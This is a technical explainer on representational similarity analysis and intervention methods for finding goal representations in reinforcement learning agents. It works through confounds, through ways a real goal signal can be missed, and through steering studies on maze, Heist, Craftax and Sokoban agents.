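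There is evidence that better stimuli help distinguish networks. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared 16 layers in each of six networks. The early layers of different networks had similar matrices when the faces were chosen at random, but when the faces were optimised to make the networks disagree, every layer's matrix was clearly distinct from those of all the other networks. However, stimuli are optimised to separate only the hypotheses the investigator includes, so if a pixel-reading network is left out, they may not distinguish it from the others.

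### States close together in time

Slowly changing activity makes neighbouring moments look alike. Suppose the courier's memory carries over between orders, and every run consists of a kitchen trip followed by a workshop trip. An investigator records a layer six times at equal intervals, three times on each trip. The layer doesn't encode the destination, but its activity drifts. Consecutive recordings have a correlation of 0.9, recordings two intervals apart have a correlation of 0.81, and so on.

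The expected squared distance between recordings *k* intervals apart is then proportional to 1 − 0.9ᵏ. Across the 15 pairs of recordings, these distances have a correlation of 0.67 with the goal matrix.

Comparing pairs of recordings equally far apart in time helps distinguish drift from a goal. The first and third kitchen recordings are two intervals apart, as are the last kitchen recording and the second workshop recording. Drift would produce the same representational distance for both pairs, while a goal would produce a larger distance for the second.

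Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, found a severe case of this in brain scans. They reanalysed data from a decision-making task with 16 states, which formed three categories based on which states tended to follow which. Standard RSA produced a similarity matrix in which the orbitofrontal cortex appeared to group the states into the same three categories. But when they replaced the scans with random numbers and ran the same analysis, they got a very similar matrix, which on average explained 84% of the variance in the matrix from the real scans.

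The structure came from the way researchers estimate responses from scans. Functional MRI measures a blood response that peaks about 6 seconds after neural activity and typically lasts more than 12 seconds. Responses to successive events therefore overlap, and researchers use regression to separate them. If *X* lists the expected time course of the response to each state, *U* is the true covariance between the states' patterns, and Σ is the covariance of the noise over time, the estimated patterns have covariance

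$$U+(X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}\Sigma X(X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1}$$

Everything after *U* is bias. If the noise is independent from moment to moment, with variance σ², the bias simplifies to σ²(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹. Suppose there are two states, each with a time course of length 1, and the overlap between them is 0.5. Then

$$(X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1.33&-0.67\\-0.67&1.33\end{pmatrix}$$

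and pure noise gives the two estimated patterns a correlation of −0.5. Intuitively, when the regression attributes too much of the signal to one event, it attributes too little to the event that overlaps with it.

The problem remains without regression. Cai and colleagues analyzed scans of people at rest as if they had been doing the 16-state task, using the raw activity 6 seconds after each imaginary event. Structure appeared again, and the predicted bias explained 51% of its variance on average. Noise in the scans persists over time, so states that tend to occur close together share some of it.

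The proposed remedy, Bayesian RSA, treats each state's pattern as unknown and averages over its possible values instead of relying on one estimate. It then searches for the covariance *U* that makes the original scans most probable. It also models how noise persists in each voxel and how fluctuations spread across voxels.

Cai and colleagues tested Bayesian RSA by adding signals with a known structure to resting scans. With the weakest signals, the matrix from standard RSA had a correlation of about −0.06 with the true one. Bayesian RSA did better overall, although comparing patterns from separate scanning runs worked better when the signal was strong and the researchers had corrected for noise shared between voxels. Some bias remained with weak signals, and adding more simulated people didn't remove it. They therefore recommend improving the design first, by balancing the conditions and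 using a different random order for each run and each person.

Blurred measurements cause part of the problem in brain imaging, but not in artificial networks, where an investigator can read every unit exactly at every step, without scanner noise or overlapping blood responses. An investigator studying these networks therefore has little need for Bayesian RSA.

Timing does affect the measured similarities if the network has memory. Cross-validating across independent runs removes the effect of random events held in memory, such as a detour, but not of a signal that is the same in every run, such as a count of the steps since the run began. Bayesian RSA would not remove that signal either, because it is part of the network's true activity. The investigator has to vary the order of the trips. If half the runs start with the trip to the workshop, a layer that only tracks time will group the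 first trips together, whatever their destination.

### Places the agent visits more often

A competent agent spends more time near the place it is heading for, so a unit that encodes only the agent's location can appear to encode its destination. Suppose a unit's activity is 0 when the agent is in the west half of the office and 1 when it is in the east half. If the agent spends 90% of its time on kitchen trips in the west half and 90% of its time on workshop trips in the east half, the unit's average activity is 0.1 on kitchen trips and 0.9 on workshop trips. This difference looks like a strong signal of the destination, even though the unit's activity within either half is the same on both kinds of trip.

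In this kind of confound, the apparent goal signal depends on how much each place contributes to the averages. The investigator can detect it by using only places the agent crosses on both kinds of trip and giving each place the same weight in both averages. A layer that encodes only place will then show no difference between the two averages.

Uneven visits can also create a false match through noise alone. Suppose the agent usually goes to the kitchen, so the investigator has six kitchen states with 100 recordings each, but only three workshop states with four recordings each. All nine states have the same true activity, and each recording has independent noise with a variance of 1. The expected squared distances per unit, without cross-validation, are as follows:

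| Pair | Number of pairs | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two kitchen states | 15 | 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02 |
| Two workshop states | 3 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.50 |
| One of each | 18 | 1/100 + 1/4 = 0.26 |

Pairs of states with the same goal are 0.10 apart on average, and pairs with different goals are 0.26 apart, even though the network doesn't distinguish any of the states. This false signal arises because there are more kitchen states than workshop states, and more recordings of each. With equal numbers of states, both averages would be 0.26, but the individual distances would still be misleading. Distances that grow as the number of recordings falls are the warning sign. Cross-validation makes all the expected distances zero.

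### Reward and stage of the trip

Suppose the kitchen is 5 steps from the desk, the workshop is 15, and each delivery earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the value at the desk is 0.59 for a kitchen order and 0.21 for a workshop order. A layer that encodes either value or the number of steps left will separate the two orders without encoding either room. Even a layer that only counts steps since the sign will partly match the goal matrix, because every state after step 5 belongs to a workshop trip.

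If value or the number of steps left explains the match, a state on a workshop trip five steps from arrival should be more similar to the start of a kitchen trip than to the start of its own trip. If the number of steps since the sign explains the match, states at the same step should be similar on both kinds of trip.

Comparing states with five steps left on both trips controls for value and steps left, but not for steps since the sign. It is better to start the agent equally far from both rooms and record both trips at the same step. If the rooms give different rewards, the investigator has to equalize them or let each room give the larger reward in half the episodes.

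### Auditing a claim

Suppose a research team claims that the courier's last recurrent layer encodes the courier's destination. They recorded the layer during ordinary runs, and its matrix had a statistically significant correlation of 0.55 with the goal matrix.

An auditor could start by running the team's analysis on data known to contain no goal. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar test as the gold standard. In that test, researchers simulate data from each rival model and check whether the analysis identifies the model that produced them. Here the auditor keeps the recorded runs but replaces the layer's activity with the agent's map position, and then with random drift. Position scores 0.50 and drift scores 0.41, so the team's score of 0.55 is weak evidence that the layer represents a destination.

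The auditor then makes new recordings, adding one control at a time. The table shows the average squared distance between states with different destinations minus the average between states with the same destination. All the numbers are invented.

| Rival explanation | Control added | Difference left |
|---|---|---|
| | None | 10 |
| Drift or the order of trips | Mix the order and cross-validate across runs | 8.5 |
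| Different places | Use places common to both trips, weighted equally | 5 |
| Different views | Have the agent carry a tray or a toolbox to either room | 4 |
| Different value or stage | Start 20 steps from both rooms, with equal rewards | 2.5 |
| The next turn | Add an entrance from which the turns are reversed | 1.5 |
| Memory of the sign | Use two signs for each room | 1 |

Controlling for what the agent sees is necessary because the agent originally carried a tray to the kitchen and a toolbox to the workshop, and could see the object throughout the trip, so it could have been reacting to the object. The auditor also checks that the agent follows the sign when the sign and the object indicate different destinations.

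Controlling for the next turn takes some arithmetic because the two entrances look different. Suppose the layer encodes the entrance, the next turn and the room in directions at right angles, so that their contributions to the squared distance between trips add. Trips to the same room from different entrances have a squared distance of 6, the sum of the entrance and turn contributions. Trips with the same turn but different rooms and entrances have a squared distance of 6.5, the sum for entrance and room. Trips from the same entrance to different rooms have a squared distance of 2.5, the sum for turn and room. The room's contribution is therefore (6.5 + 2.5 − 6)/2 = 1.5.

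That 1.5 still includes any memory of the sign. When the auditor adds a second sign for each room, trips to the same room with different signs differ by 0.5. If memories of any two signs differ by the same amount, subtracting this 0.5 from the 1.5 leaves a difference of 1 due to the room.

Finally, the auditor repeats the series on an untrained copy of the agent and on a copy trained with a small discount factor. The remaining difference is 0 for the untrained copy and 0.1 for the other, so neither the architecture nor training on near-term rewards is enough to explain the result.

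The claim has passed, but only a tenth of the original difference remains. This final figure is more informative than the size of each drop, because many confounds overlap. If the auditor had controlled for views before places, the views might have seemed to matter more.

The layer might still encode something other than the destination, such as the rest of the route after the next turn, the tiles the agent expects to see near the kitchen, or what it has to do with the object when it arrives. All of these change with the destination across the recordings. The auditor could swap the floors of the two wings, or make the agent perform the same action in both rooms, but there may be another confound that nobody has listed. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that can completely eliminate unknown confounds when both the stimuli and the systems are complex. The auditor of a simulated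 office is better placed than a researcher with a collection of photographs, because the simulator's code lists everything that can vary.

Even if the remaining difference does represent the room, the policy may not use it to choose the agent's actions.

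## How a real goal can be missed or distorted

An agent can keep track of its destination and still score badly against the goal matrix. A dissimilarity matrix weights each property by how much it changes the network's activity, but a small signal can steer behaviour as well as a large one. Two networks that compute the same thing can even produce opposite matrices.

### A small signal beside a large one

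For example, a layer of four units could represent the six corridor states, A1 to B3. The first three units each mark a different position, with an activation of 7.07 at that position and 0 at the other two. The fourth unit's activation is 0.5 on trips to arm A and −0.5 on trips to arm B. A difference in position adds 100 to the squared distance between two states, and a difference in goal adds 1.

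| Pairs | Number | Squared distance | Goal matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same goal, different positions | 6 | 100 | 0 |
| Different goals, same position | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different goals, different positions | 6 | 101 | 1 |

The fourth unit gives the destination without error, yet the layer's matrix has a correlation of −0.40 with the goal matrix. A layer that encoded only position would score −0.41. Linear CKA doesn't help much either. It is only 0.01 because the goal accounts for just 0.7% of the variance in activity.

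The next layer can still make full use of the fourth unit by giving it a large weight. If we multiply that unit's activity by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but the correlation with the goal matrix is now 0.67.

Without noise, regression on both matrices again recovers the exact weights, here 100 and 1. With noise, Diedrichsen and colleagues show that the variance of an estimated squared distance rises linearly with the true squared distance. If the measured difference between two states is off by about 0.1 in each unit, a squared distance of 1 is off by about 0.2, but a squared distance of 100 is off by about 2, which is twice the entire goal term.

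In the full design, every position occurs with both goals, so these large errors cancel out of the goal weight. The weight is off by only about 0.12, although the partial correlation with the goal drops from 1 to about 0.3. Without recordings of B3, the errors no longer cancel, and the goal weight is off by about 0.7. The average distance over the two remaining matched pairs, A1–B1 and A2–B2, is off by only 0.14, so noise is another reason to prefer matched pairs to regression.

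Another option is to split the measured matrix into parts before testing it. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with similarity matrices that combined several known properties with noise. Ordinary RSA, which compares each property with the whole matrix, had little power to detect properties that contributed little variance. The paper's method first splits the matrix into non-negative dimensions and then tests each property against its best-matching dimension. It detected the properties at noise levels where RSA missed them. However, the simulated properties were of the additive, non-negative kind the method looks for, so its advantage may be smaller on an agent's recurrent layer.

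### Easy features take up most of the variance

Trained networks can be nearly as lopsided as the invented four-unit layer. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two features of a list of 32 binary inputs, with a separate output for each feature. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The trained networks computed both perfectly on new lists.

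Both features play the same role in the last layer before the output, where a weighted sum has to recover each of them. But *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a review of this work for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%. The hard feature's smaller signal still affected the output, since pushing the activity along that feature's direction flipped the answer for the hard feature and left the answer for the easy one unchanged.

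Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The gap narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, but it disappeared only when they also counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs as part of the hard feature, instead of just the odd-or-even result. Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them.

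An agent may well learn to avoid walls long before it learns which room to head for, and it may visit some rooms rarely. Both would tend to shrink the goal's share of the variance. But the networks that showed this bias learned from labelled examples instead of reward, and the bias doesn't always favour the easy feature. In one experiment, shape accounted for most of the variance in image networks with shortcut connections between layers (ResNets), although they learned colour faster.

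The bias can make RSA rank networks wrongly. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks that each computed a pair of features. Two networks that computed the same pair of hard features looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. A network trained on one easy and one hard feature looked very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) had already reported this second result in *What shapes feature representations?* By the same logic, an agent that reacts to what it sees and also tracks a destination could look almost identical to one that only reacts.

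Noise ceilings can mislead for the same reason. In one comparison in the 2026 review by Lampinen and colleagues, networks trained on several easy features matched the hard-feature networks better than the hard-feature networks matched each other. The easy-feature networks would therefore have exceeded a ceiling based on agreement among the hard-feature networks, even though they couldn't do the hard tasks.

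Reducing the data's dimensionality before the analysis makes this problem worse. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two largest principal components of one network's activity, accuracy on the easy answer was still perfect, but accuracy on the hard answer was at chance until they kept at least four components.

Some similarity measures barely register the loss of small components. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) describes a test on the last layer of the language model BERT. The researchers deleted principal components, starting with the smallest, and recorded how much they had to delete before each measure detected a change. They also recorded how accurately a linear readout could still judge the sentiment of a sentence at that point, compared with 80% for the intact layer and 50% for guessing.

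| Measure | Components deleted before it detects a change | Readout accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |

Bo and colleagues ranked measures by how well they tracked behaviour, and canonical correlation came last, but a weighted version of it is the most sensitive here. A measure that sorts networks well into broad groups may be poor at finding a weak goal signal.

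### The same answer from opposite matrices

RSA can also miss a goal that accounts for much of the variance in a network's activity. Suppose the cue is a circle or a square, coloured red or green. A red circle or a green square means arm A, and a red square or a green circle means arm B. Neither colour nor shape alone determines the arm, so the network has to combine them using exclusive or (XOR). Hermann and Lampinen point out that two hidden units can do this in more than one way. In network 1, the first unit responds if the cue is red, a circle, or both, and the second responds only if it is both. In network 2, one unit responds to the red square and the other to the green circle.

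| Cue | Arm | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green square | A | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Red circle | A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Red square | B | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Green circle | B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

A weighted sum recovers the arm from either network, using the first unit minus the second in network 1 and the two added together in network 2. But network 1 represents the two B cues identically and puts the two A cues at a squared distance of 2, and network 2 does the reverse. All other pairs are at a squared distance of 1 in both networks. The two networks' distance matrices therefore have a correlation of −1 with each other and 0 with the goal matrix. A unit in the next layer that computed the weighted sum would match the goal matrix perfectly, so it makes sense to test several layers.

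Larger networks probably contain a mixture of such solutions, which would explain why trained networks are rarely opposites. Still, Hermann and Lampinen found that networks were less similar to each other on harder tasks. The matrices of image networks trained to recognise texture correlated with each other at 0.41, compared with 0.62 for untrained networks.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom a network has in the simplest case, a linear network with one hidden layer. Its output is $W_2W_1x$, where *x* is the input and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the two sets of weights. For any invertible matrix *Q*,

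$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x = W_2W_1x$$

so the output stays the same while the hidden activity changes from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$. Multiplying the goal unit by 10 in the corridor example was a change of this kind. Braun and colleagues show that the same function permits almost any similarity matrix, and they illustrate this with a solution whose hidden patterns trace the outline of an elephant.

Networks that do the same task can have different similarity matrices, but the training data determine the matrix completely if either the weights, or the hidden activity and output weights together, are as small as the task allows. Requiring a network to withstand noise in its weights also pushes it towards a matrix that reflects the task, but requiring it to withstand noise in its inputs or perform well on new data does not. Simulations of nonlinear networks gave similar results. An agent trained with a penalty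 on large weights may therefore have a more trustworthy matrix than one trained without it, though the proofs don't extend to recurrent agents.

### Shifting a ring of tuning curves

Even a very restricted change can alter the matrix. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) consider neurons whose preferred directions are evenly spaced around a circle. They rotate all the preferred directions by an angle φ and change nothing else.

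With four neurons, the preferred directions are φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°. Each neuron's activity is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the stimulus, or zero if that cosine is negative. For φ between 0° and 90°, stimuli at 0° and 90° produce the patterns

$$h(0°)=(\cos\varphi,\,0,\,0,\,\sin\varphi), \qquad h(90°)=(\sin\varphi,\,\cos\varphi,\,0,\,0)$$

Only the first neuron responds to both, so the similarity of the two patterns (their dot product) is sin φ cos φ. Opposite stimuli have no active neuron in common, so their similarity is always 0.

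| φ | Similarity of neighbours | Squared distance, neighbours | Squared distance, opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 15° | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 30° | 0.43 | 1.13 | 2 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Past 45° the similarity falls again, and at 90° each neuron has switched to its neighbour's direction. If these directions were an agent's possible destinations, the network with φ at 0° would seem to represent them as four unrelated labels, and the network with φ at 45° as points on a compass. The CKA between the two networks is 0.82.

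Both networks hold the same information. Multiplying each neuron's preferred direction by its activity and adding the results recovers the stimulus. With φ at 45° and a stimulus at 0°, two neurons are active at 0.71, and the sum is 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.71 × (0.71, −0.71) = (1, 0), which is the direction of the stimulus. The readout weights must rotate with φ, so an investigator should train a new readout for each network.

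More neurons reduce the problem if each still covers half the circle. The similarity of neighbours, scaled so that each pattern's similarity to itself is 1, varies by 0.5 with four neurons, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with 16. But narrower tuning brings the problem back, and training can leave a large layer with few distinct neurons. In one simulation, 15 neurons lined up along four directions. In another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons.

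Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to reproduce rotated versions of one handwritten character. The further apart two networks were in φ, the lower their CKA (r = −0.91). But φ had no clear relation to how well a network reproduced the images (r = 0.03). Subtracting the similarity of the inputs, as Cui and colleagues do, does not generally remove this effect.

### Symmetric arenas and mazes

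Rotating the neurons' preferred directions is harmless only if all directions are equivalent in the task. In their proof, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth assume that every direction is equally common, that rotating the input rotates the correct output by the same angle, and that errors of the same size are penalized equally in every direction. Noise in the neurons does not affect the result if it depends only on their activity. An agent in a plain round arena, with a target that can appear anywhere around the edge, would meet these conditions, so its task would not determine φ.

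Suppose the target appears only at four doors, 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. When the target is at a door, the total activity of the four neurons is cos φ + sin φ, which is 1 when φ is 0° and 1.41 when φ is 45°. A penalty on activity would therefore favour 0°. With targets in every direction, the average total is the same for every φ, so the penalty favours none of them. A landmark on one wall, or a direction in which mistakes have worse consequences, could also fix φ.

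Most mazes have only a few symmetries, such as mirror images or quarter turns, instead of a continuous range of rotations. In a mirror-symmetric maze with targets equally common on both sides, one agent's activity in each state could be exactly what another agent's is in the mirror-image state. The two agents would perform equally well, but their matrices might match only after the investigator swapped left and right in one of them. Because there are so few possible swaps, the investigator can try them all and keep the best match, provided they do the same for the shuffled data in the significance test.

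The problem doesn't arise in every symmetric maze. A single fixed goal rules out any symmetry that would move it. If a network gives mirror-image states the same activity, as the value-based networks studied by Halvagal and colleagues roughly did, swapping those states barely changes its matrix. In the two-armed corridor, exchanging A and B leaves the goal matrix unchanged, so the exchange can't stop a goal code from matching it.

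### What a linear readout adds

In all three invented examples, a linear readout can recover information that the matrix comparison obscures: the small goal unit in the corridor, the arm in both XOR networks, and the direction for every φ. The readout can give a weak signal a large weight, whereas RSA uses the distances without reweighting them.

A readout is still somewhat biased towards strong signals. Lampinen and colleagues note that noise obscures weak signals more, and that the usual penalty on large readout weights also makes them harder to decode. In the corridor example, suppose each unit varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 1. A readout from a single recording can then distinguish position 1 from position 2 almost perfectly, because their representations are 10 apart. The representations of the two goals are only 1 apart, so even the best readout identifies the correct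 arm just 69% of the time.

A successful readout can also be weaker evidence than it seems. In a layer with hundreds of units, a weighted sum can usually separate six states into any two groups of three, including meaningless ones. Testing on new episodes of the same six states won't reveal this problem. A better test is to train the readout at positions 1 and 2 and test it at position 3. Success there shows that the goal has a similar code at different positions, but failure doesn't show that the goal is absent. For example, a readout trained on the green cues in either XOR network would get one of the two red cues wrong.

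Readouts, like RSA, need an untrained copy for comparison. Hermann and Lampinen could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained image network. Confounds such as wall colour can also mislead both methods.

A failed test also does not rule out a goal represented in some other format. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear readout that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting them. Such a system uses information that no simple readout could find, although it is too slow for most practical purposes.

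A readout doesn't reveal how a network arranges its goals, either. It succeeds equally well on the ring at 0° and at 45°, and only the matrix shows that neighbouring directions have distinct representations in one network and similar ones in the other. That difference may matter when predicting how the agent would respond to a new destination between two familiar ones.

An agent can hold readable information and still act badly. *When Does Reward Teach State?* includes tests of small recurrent agents that chose about half the symbols in a sequence. In one task, the agent earned a reward if the sequence ended in 1000. A linear readout identified how much of that ending was already in place, with accuracy 62 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common state, but the agent earned only 41% of the best possible reward. Across nine tasks in which agents fell well short of the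 best reward, the readout's advantage over guessing ranged from 3 to 65 points, so poor performance gave little indication of whether the agent held the information.

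## Checking by intervention whether the agent uses the goal information

A dissimilarity matrix depends only on a layer's activity, so it can't show whether the rest of the network uses that activity. In the four-unit corridor layer, only the fourth unit distinguishes the two arms. If every weight from that unit to the policy were zero, the matrix would not change and a readout would still recover the arm, but some other part of the network would have to produce the turn at position 3. When the actor and critic share layers, those layers could easily encode the destination without the policy using it, because the critic may use it to estimate value.

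To test whether the agent uses the goal information, the investigator has to change the activity and see where the agent goes. Merel and colleagues silenced units in the virtual rodent, but silencing a unit removes all the information it carries. Replacing the goal-related activity with activity from a trip to another destination is more informative, because it tests a specific prediction, that the agent should go to that destination instead.

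### Swapping one destination for another

Take the courier agent again. The investigator runs many kitchen trips and workshop trips, picks a moment when the view, the step count and the next action are the same, and averages the layer's activity for each room. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the goal direction *w*. On a new kitchen trip with activity *h*, the investigator replaces only the part that lies along *w*, using activity *h*′ from a workshop trip:

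$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \left[(h' - h)\cdot w\right]w$$

In the corridor layer, a swap from arm A to arm B changes the fourth unit from 0.5 to −0.5 and leaves the position units unchanged.

The test has to change only the part of the agent's memory that supposedly carries the goal. If the whole memory is copied from a workshop trip and the view is the same, the agent is in exactly the situation it was in on that trip. It will carry on to the workshop wherever the network keeps the destination, so copying everything can't show whether the supposed part carries the goal. In a long short-term memory network, that part may include both the memory cells and the output, since unaltered cells could restore the old destination one step later.

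Any large disturbance can send an agent off course, so the investigator repeats the test with a random change of the same length. In a layer of *n* units, on average 1/*n* of the random change's squared length lies along the goal direction. That share is negligible in a layer of 500 units, but in a layer of four it is a quarter, which is too much for a good control. In large layers, however, activity often varies along relatively few directions, and a random change points mostly along the others, which later layers may ignore. A stricter control uses the difference in activity between two trips to the same room, one with a detour and one without, scaled to the same length.

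Suppose 2 of 100 unaltered kitchen trips end in the workshop. The number is 5 with a random change, 4 with the difference between two kitchen trips, and 83 with the goal swap. The policy evidently uses the goal direction. If the courier had instead stopped or wandered on those 83 trips, the direction would still affect behaviour, but there would be no evidence that it represented a destination.

The 83 trips could still be the work of a reflex. The workshop activity might trigger a habit of turning right at every junction, which happens to lead from the front desk to the workshop. Changing the route separates the possibilities:

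| Test | Goal | Reflex selected by context | Unused by-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap on the usual route | Goes to the workshop | Goes to the workshop | Goes to the kitchen |
| Swap after a start from another entrance | Goes to the workshop | Makes the usual turns and ends up elsewhere | Goes to the kitchen |
| Swap with the usual corridor blocked | Finds another way to the workshop | Stops, or keeps trying the blocked corridor | Goes to the kitchen |

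The courier must be able to follow these routes on ordinary workshop trips, or its failure would show only a lack of skill. The routes should also be new to it, because an agent with a separate learned response to each entrance and each blocked corridor would pass on familiar routes.

A successful swap might also have replaced the courier's memory of the sign. With two signs for each room, the investigator can compute *w* from trips with one pair of signs and test it on trips with the other pair.

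It is harder to show that the agent does not use the goal information. A swap may fail to change the agent's behavior because another layer also holds a copy of the destination, or because *w* was slightly wrong. Before concluding that the policy does not use the goal, the investigator should change several layers at once and check that the same procedure works on something the policy certainly uses, such as the next action.

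### Moving the cheese inside a maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, made a swap of this kind in an agent that looks for cheese. Its convolutional network receives a picture of the whole maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five block of squares. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Using three distances, including the number of steps to the cheese from the point where the two routes split, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese was 71.4% accurate.

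About halfway through the network, the activity forms 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. The researchers inspected these grids and picked out 11 channels whose activity followed the cheese. They then replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

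A further experiment used randomly chosen channels as a control and averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

A different cheese location increased the effect only in the cheese-tracking channels. But 0.88 of the 1.26 percentage points for these channels appeared even when the location was the same, so they also affect behaviour through other features of the maze. The percentages are presumably small because most squares in a maze have only one sensible next move.

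Mini and colleagues also found that setting one activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value often drew the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, though less reliably for places far from the route to the top-right corner. They scored each attempt by the agent's average probability, per step, of moving towards the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese's location. An investigator who had silenced only the 11 channels might have underestimated how much the agent relies on that location.

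The policy uses these channels, and it can reach a new target in mazes with different layouts, which a fixed series of turns could not do. But the channels' activity depends only on the current picture, which includes the cheese, so editing a channel may amount to showing the agent cheese that isn't there. Similarly, when the researchers subtracted the difference between activity with and without cheese, the agent often behaved as if they had hidden the cheese. An agent can follow a long route without remembering where it is going if it finds its target again at every step.

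### Several targets in one network

In Heist, a game from the same collection as the maze, the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks that guard a gem. Experimenters trained a smaller convolutional network on this game and recorded its activity while they changed only the object at the end of a corridor. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different average levels.

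The experimenters then placed the objects in the four arms of a maze without locks. The unaltered agent went for the blue key in 93% of trials. When the experimenters added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key in 94%. When they subtracted 5.8 instead, it went for the red key in 52%. Correlation distance ignores each pattern's average, so RSA with this measure would put the original and shifted patterns at a distance of 0, even though the agent goes for different keys.

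The shift may have changed the apparent stage of the game instead of specifying a new target. In ordinary play, strongly negative activity marked the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit, and the activity rose towards zero as the agent collected each object. Raising all the activity therefore imitated a later stage, when the green key comes next. In another test, the experimenters set the activity for three arms to zero, and the agent always went to the fourth. When they shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms. The activity therefore encoded where to go without identifying the object there.

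### Reflexes in a Craftax agent

*Searching for Goals* describes a less successful attempt to redirect an agent. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, and earns rewards for achievements such as gathering resources, fighting monsters and making tools. Its network is a transformer with about 5 million weights and a store of past observations.

Linear readouts of the agent's activity predicted several candidate goals accurately, but so did readouts of the raw observations. Adding the readouts' directions to the activity did not make the agent pursue other goals. Changing the weights worked better. A copy of the agent was trained for another 50 million steps with a different reward, for example only for killing cows, and with a penalty for large changes to the weights. The weights that had changed most were then copied into the original agent. Copying 500 to 50,000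 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new task as the retrained one.

*Searching for Goals* concludes that the agent has partly retargetable reflexes, each tied to a particular goal, and no long-horizon reasoning that an experimenter could redirect to a new goal. For instance, retraining for coal may only strengthen habits that already help the agent gather coal.

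The evidence for reflexes is suggestive, but the failed steering is weak evidence against goals. In Craftax, the current view and the agent's inventory often make the best next task obvious. In those states, a readout of the agent's activity could hardly be more accurate than a readout of its observations, even if the agent held a goal. A fairer test would use pairs of states with the same observation but different goals. The copied weights are also hard to interpret because they come from new training. Copying them shows how little has to change for the agent to behave differently, but the original agent may never have used those weights to choose between goals. Copying the same number of weights from an agent retrained on its original reward would show how much of the effect depends on the new reward.

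### Plans in Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent convolutional agent that had learned Sokoban without a built-in model of how the game works. They defined planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and choosing actions accordingly.

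The researchers trained a readout to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it, or "never" if it would not. A second readout did the same for the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Both did far better than readouts of the raw observation. Together, their predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate as the network kept computing.

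To test whether the agent followed these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the readout's "never" direction at squares on the short route, and the direction for the long route's first move at the square where that route began. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar length.

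| Layer | Agent's route: readout | Agent's route: random | Box's route: readout | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes succeeded surprisingly often, so a success rate of 56% would be much less impressive without the control. Their success rates for the agent's route also varied widely, with a standard deviation across the five random versions of more than 30 percentage points in every layer, so testing only one random direction could have given almost any baseline.

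The intervention specified only the start of the long route, and the agent worked out the rest. This is much stronger evidence of planning than a change in the next move would be. However, the intervention changed the agent's route but not its goal, since the boxes still had to reach the same kind of target.

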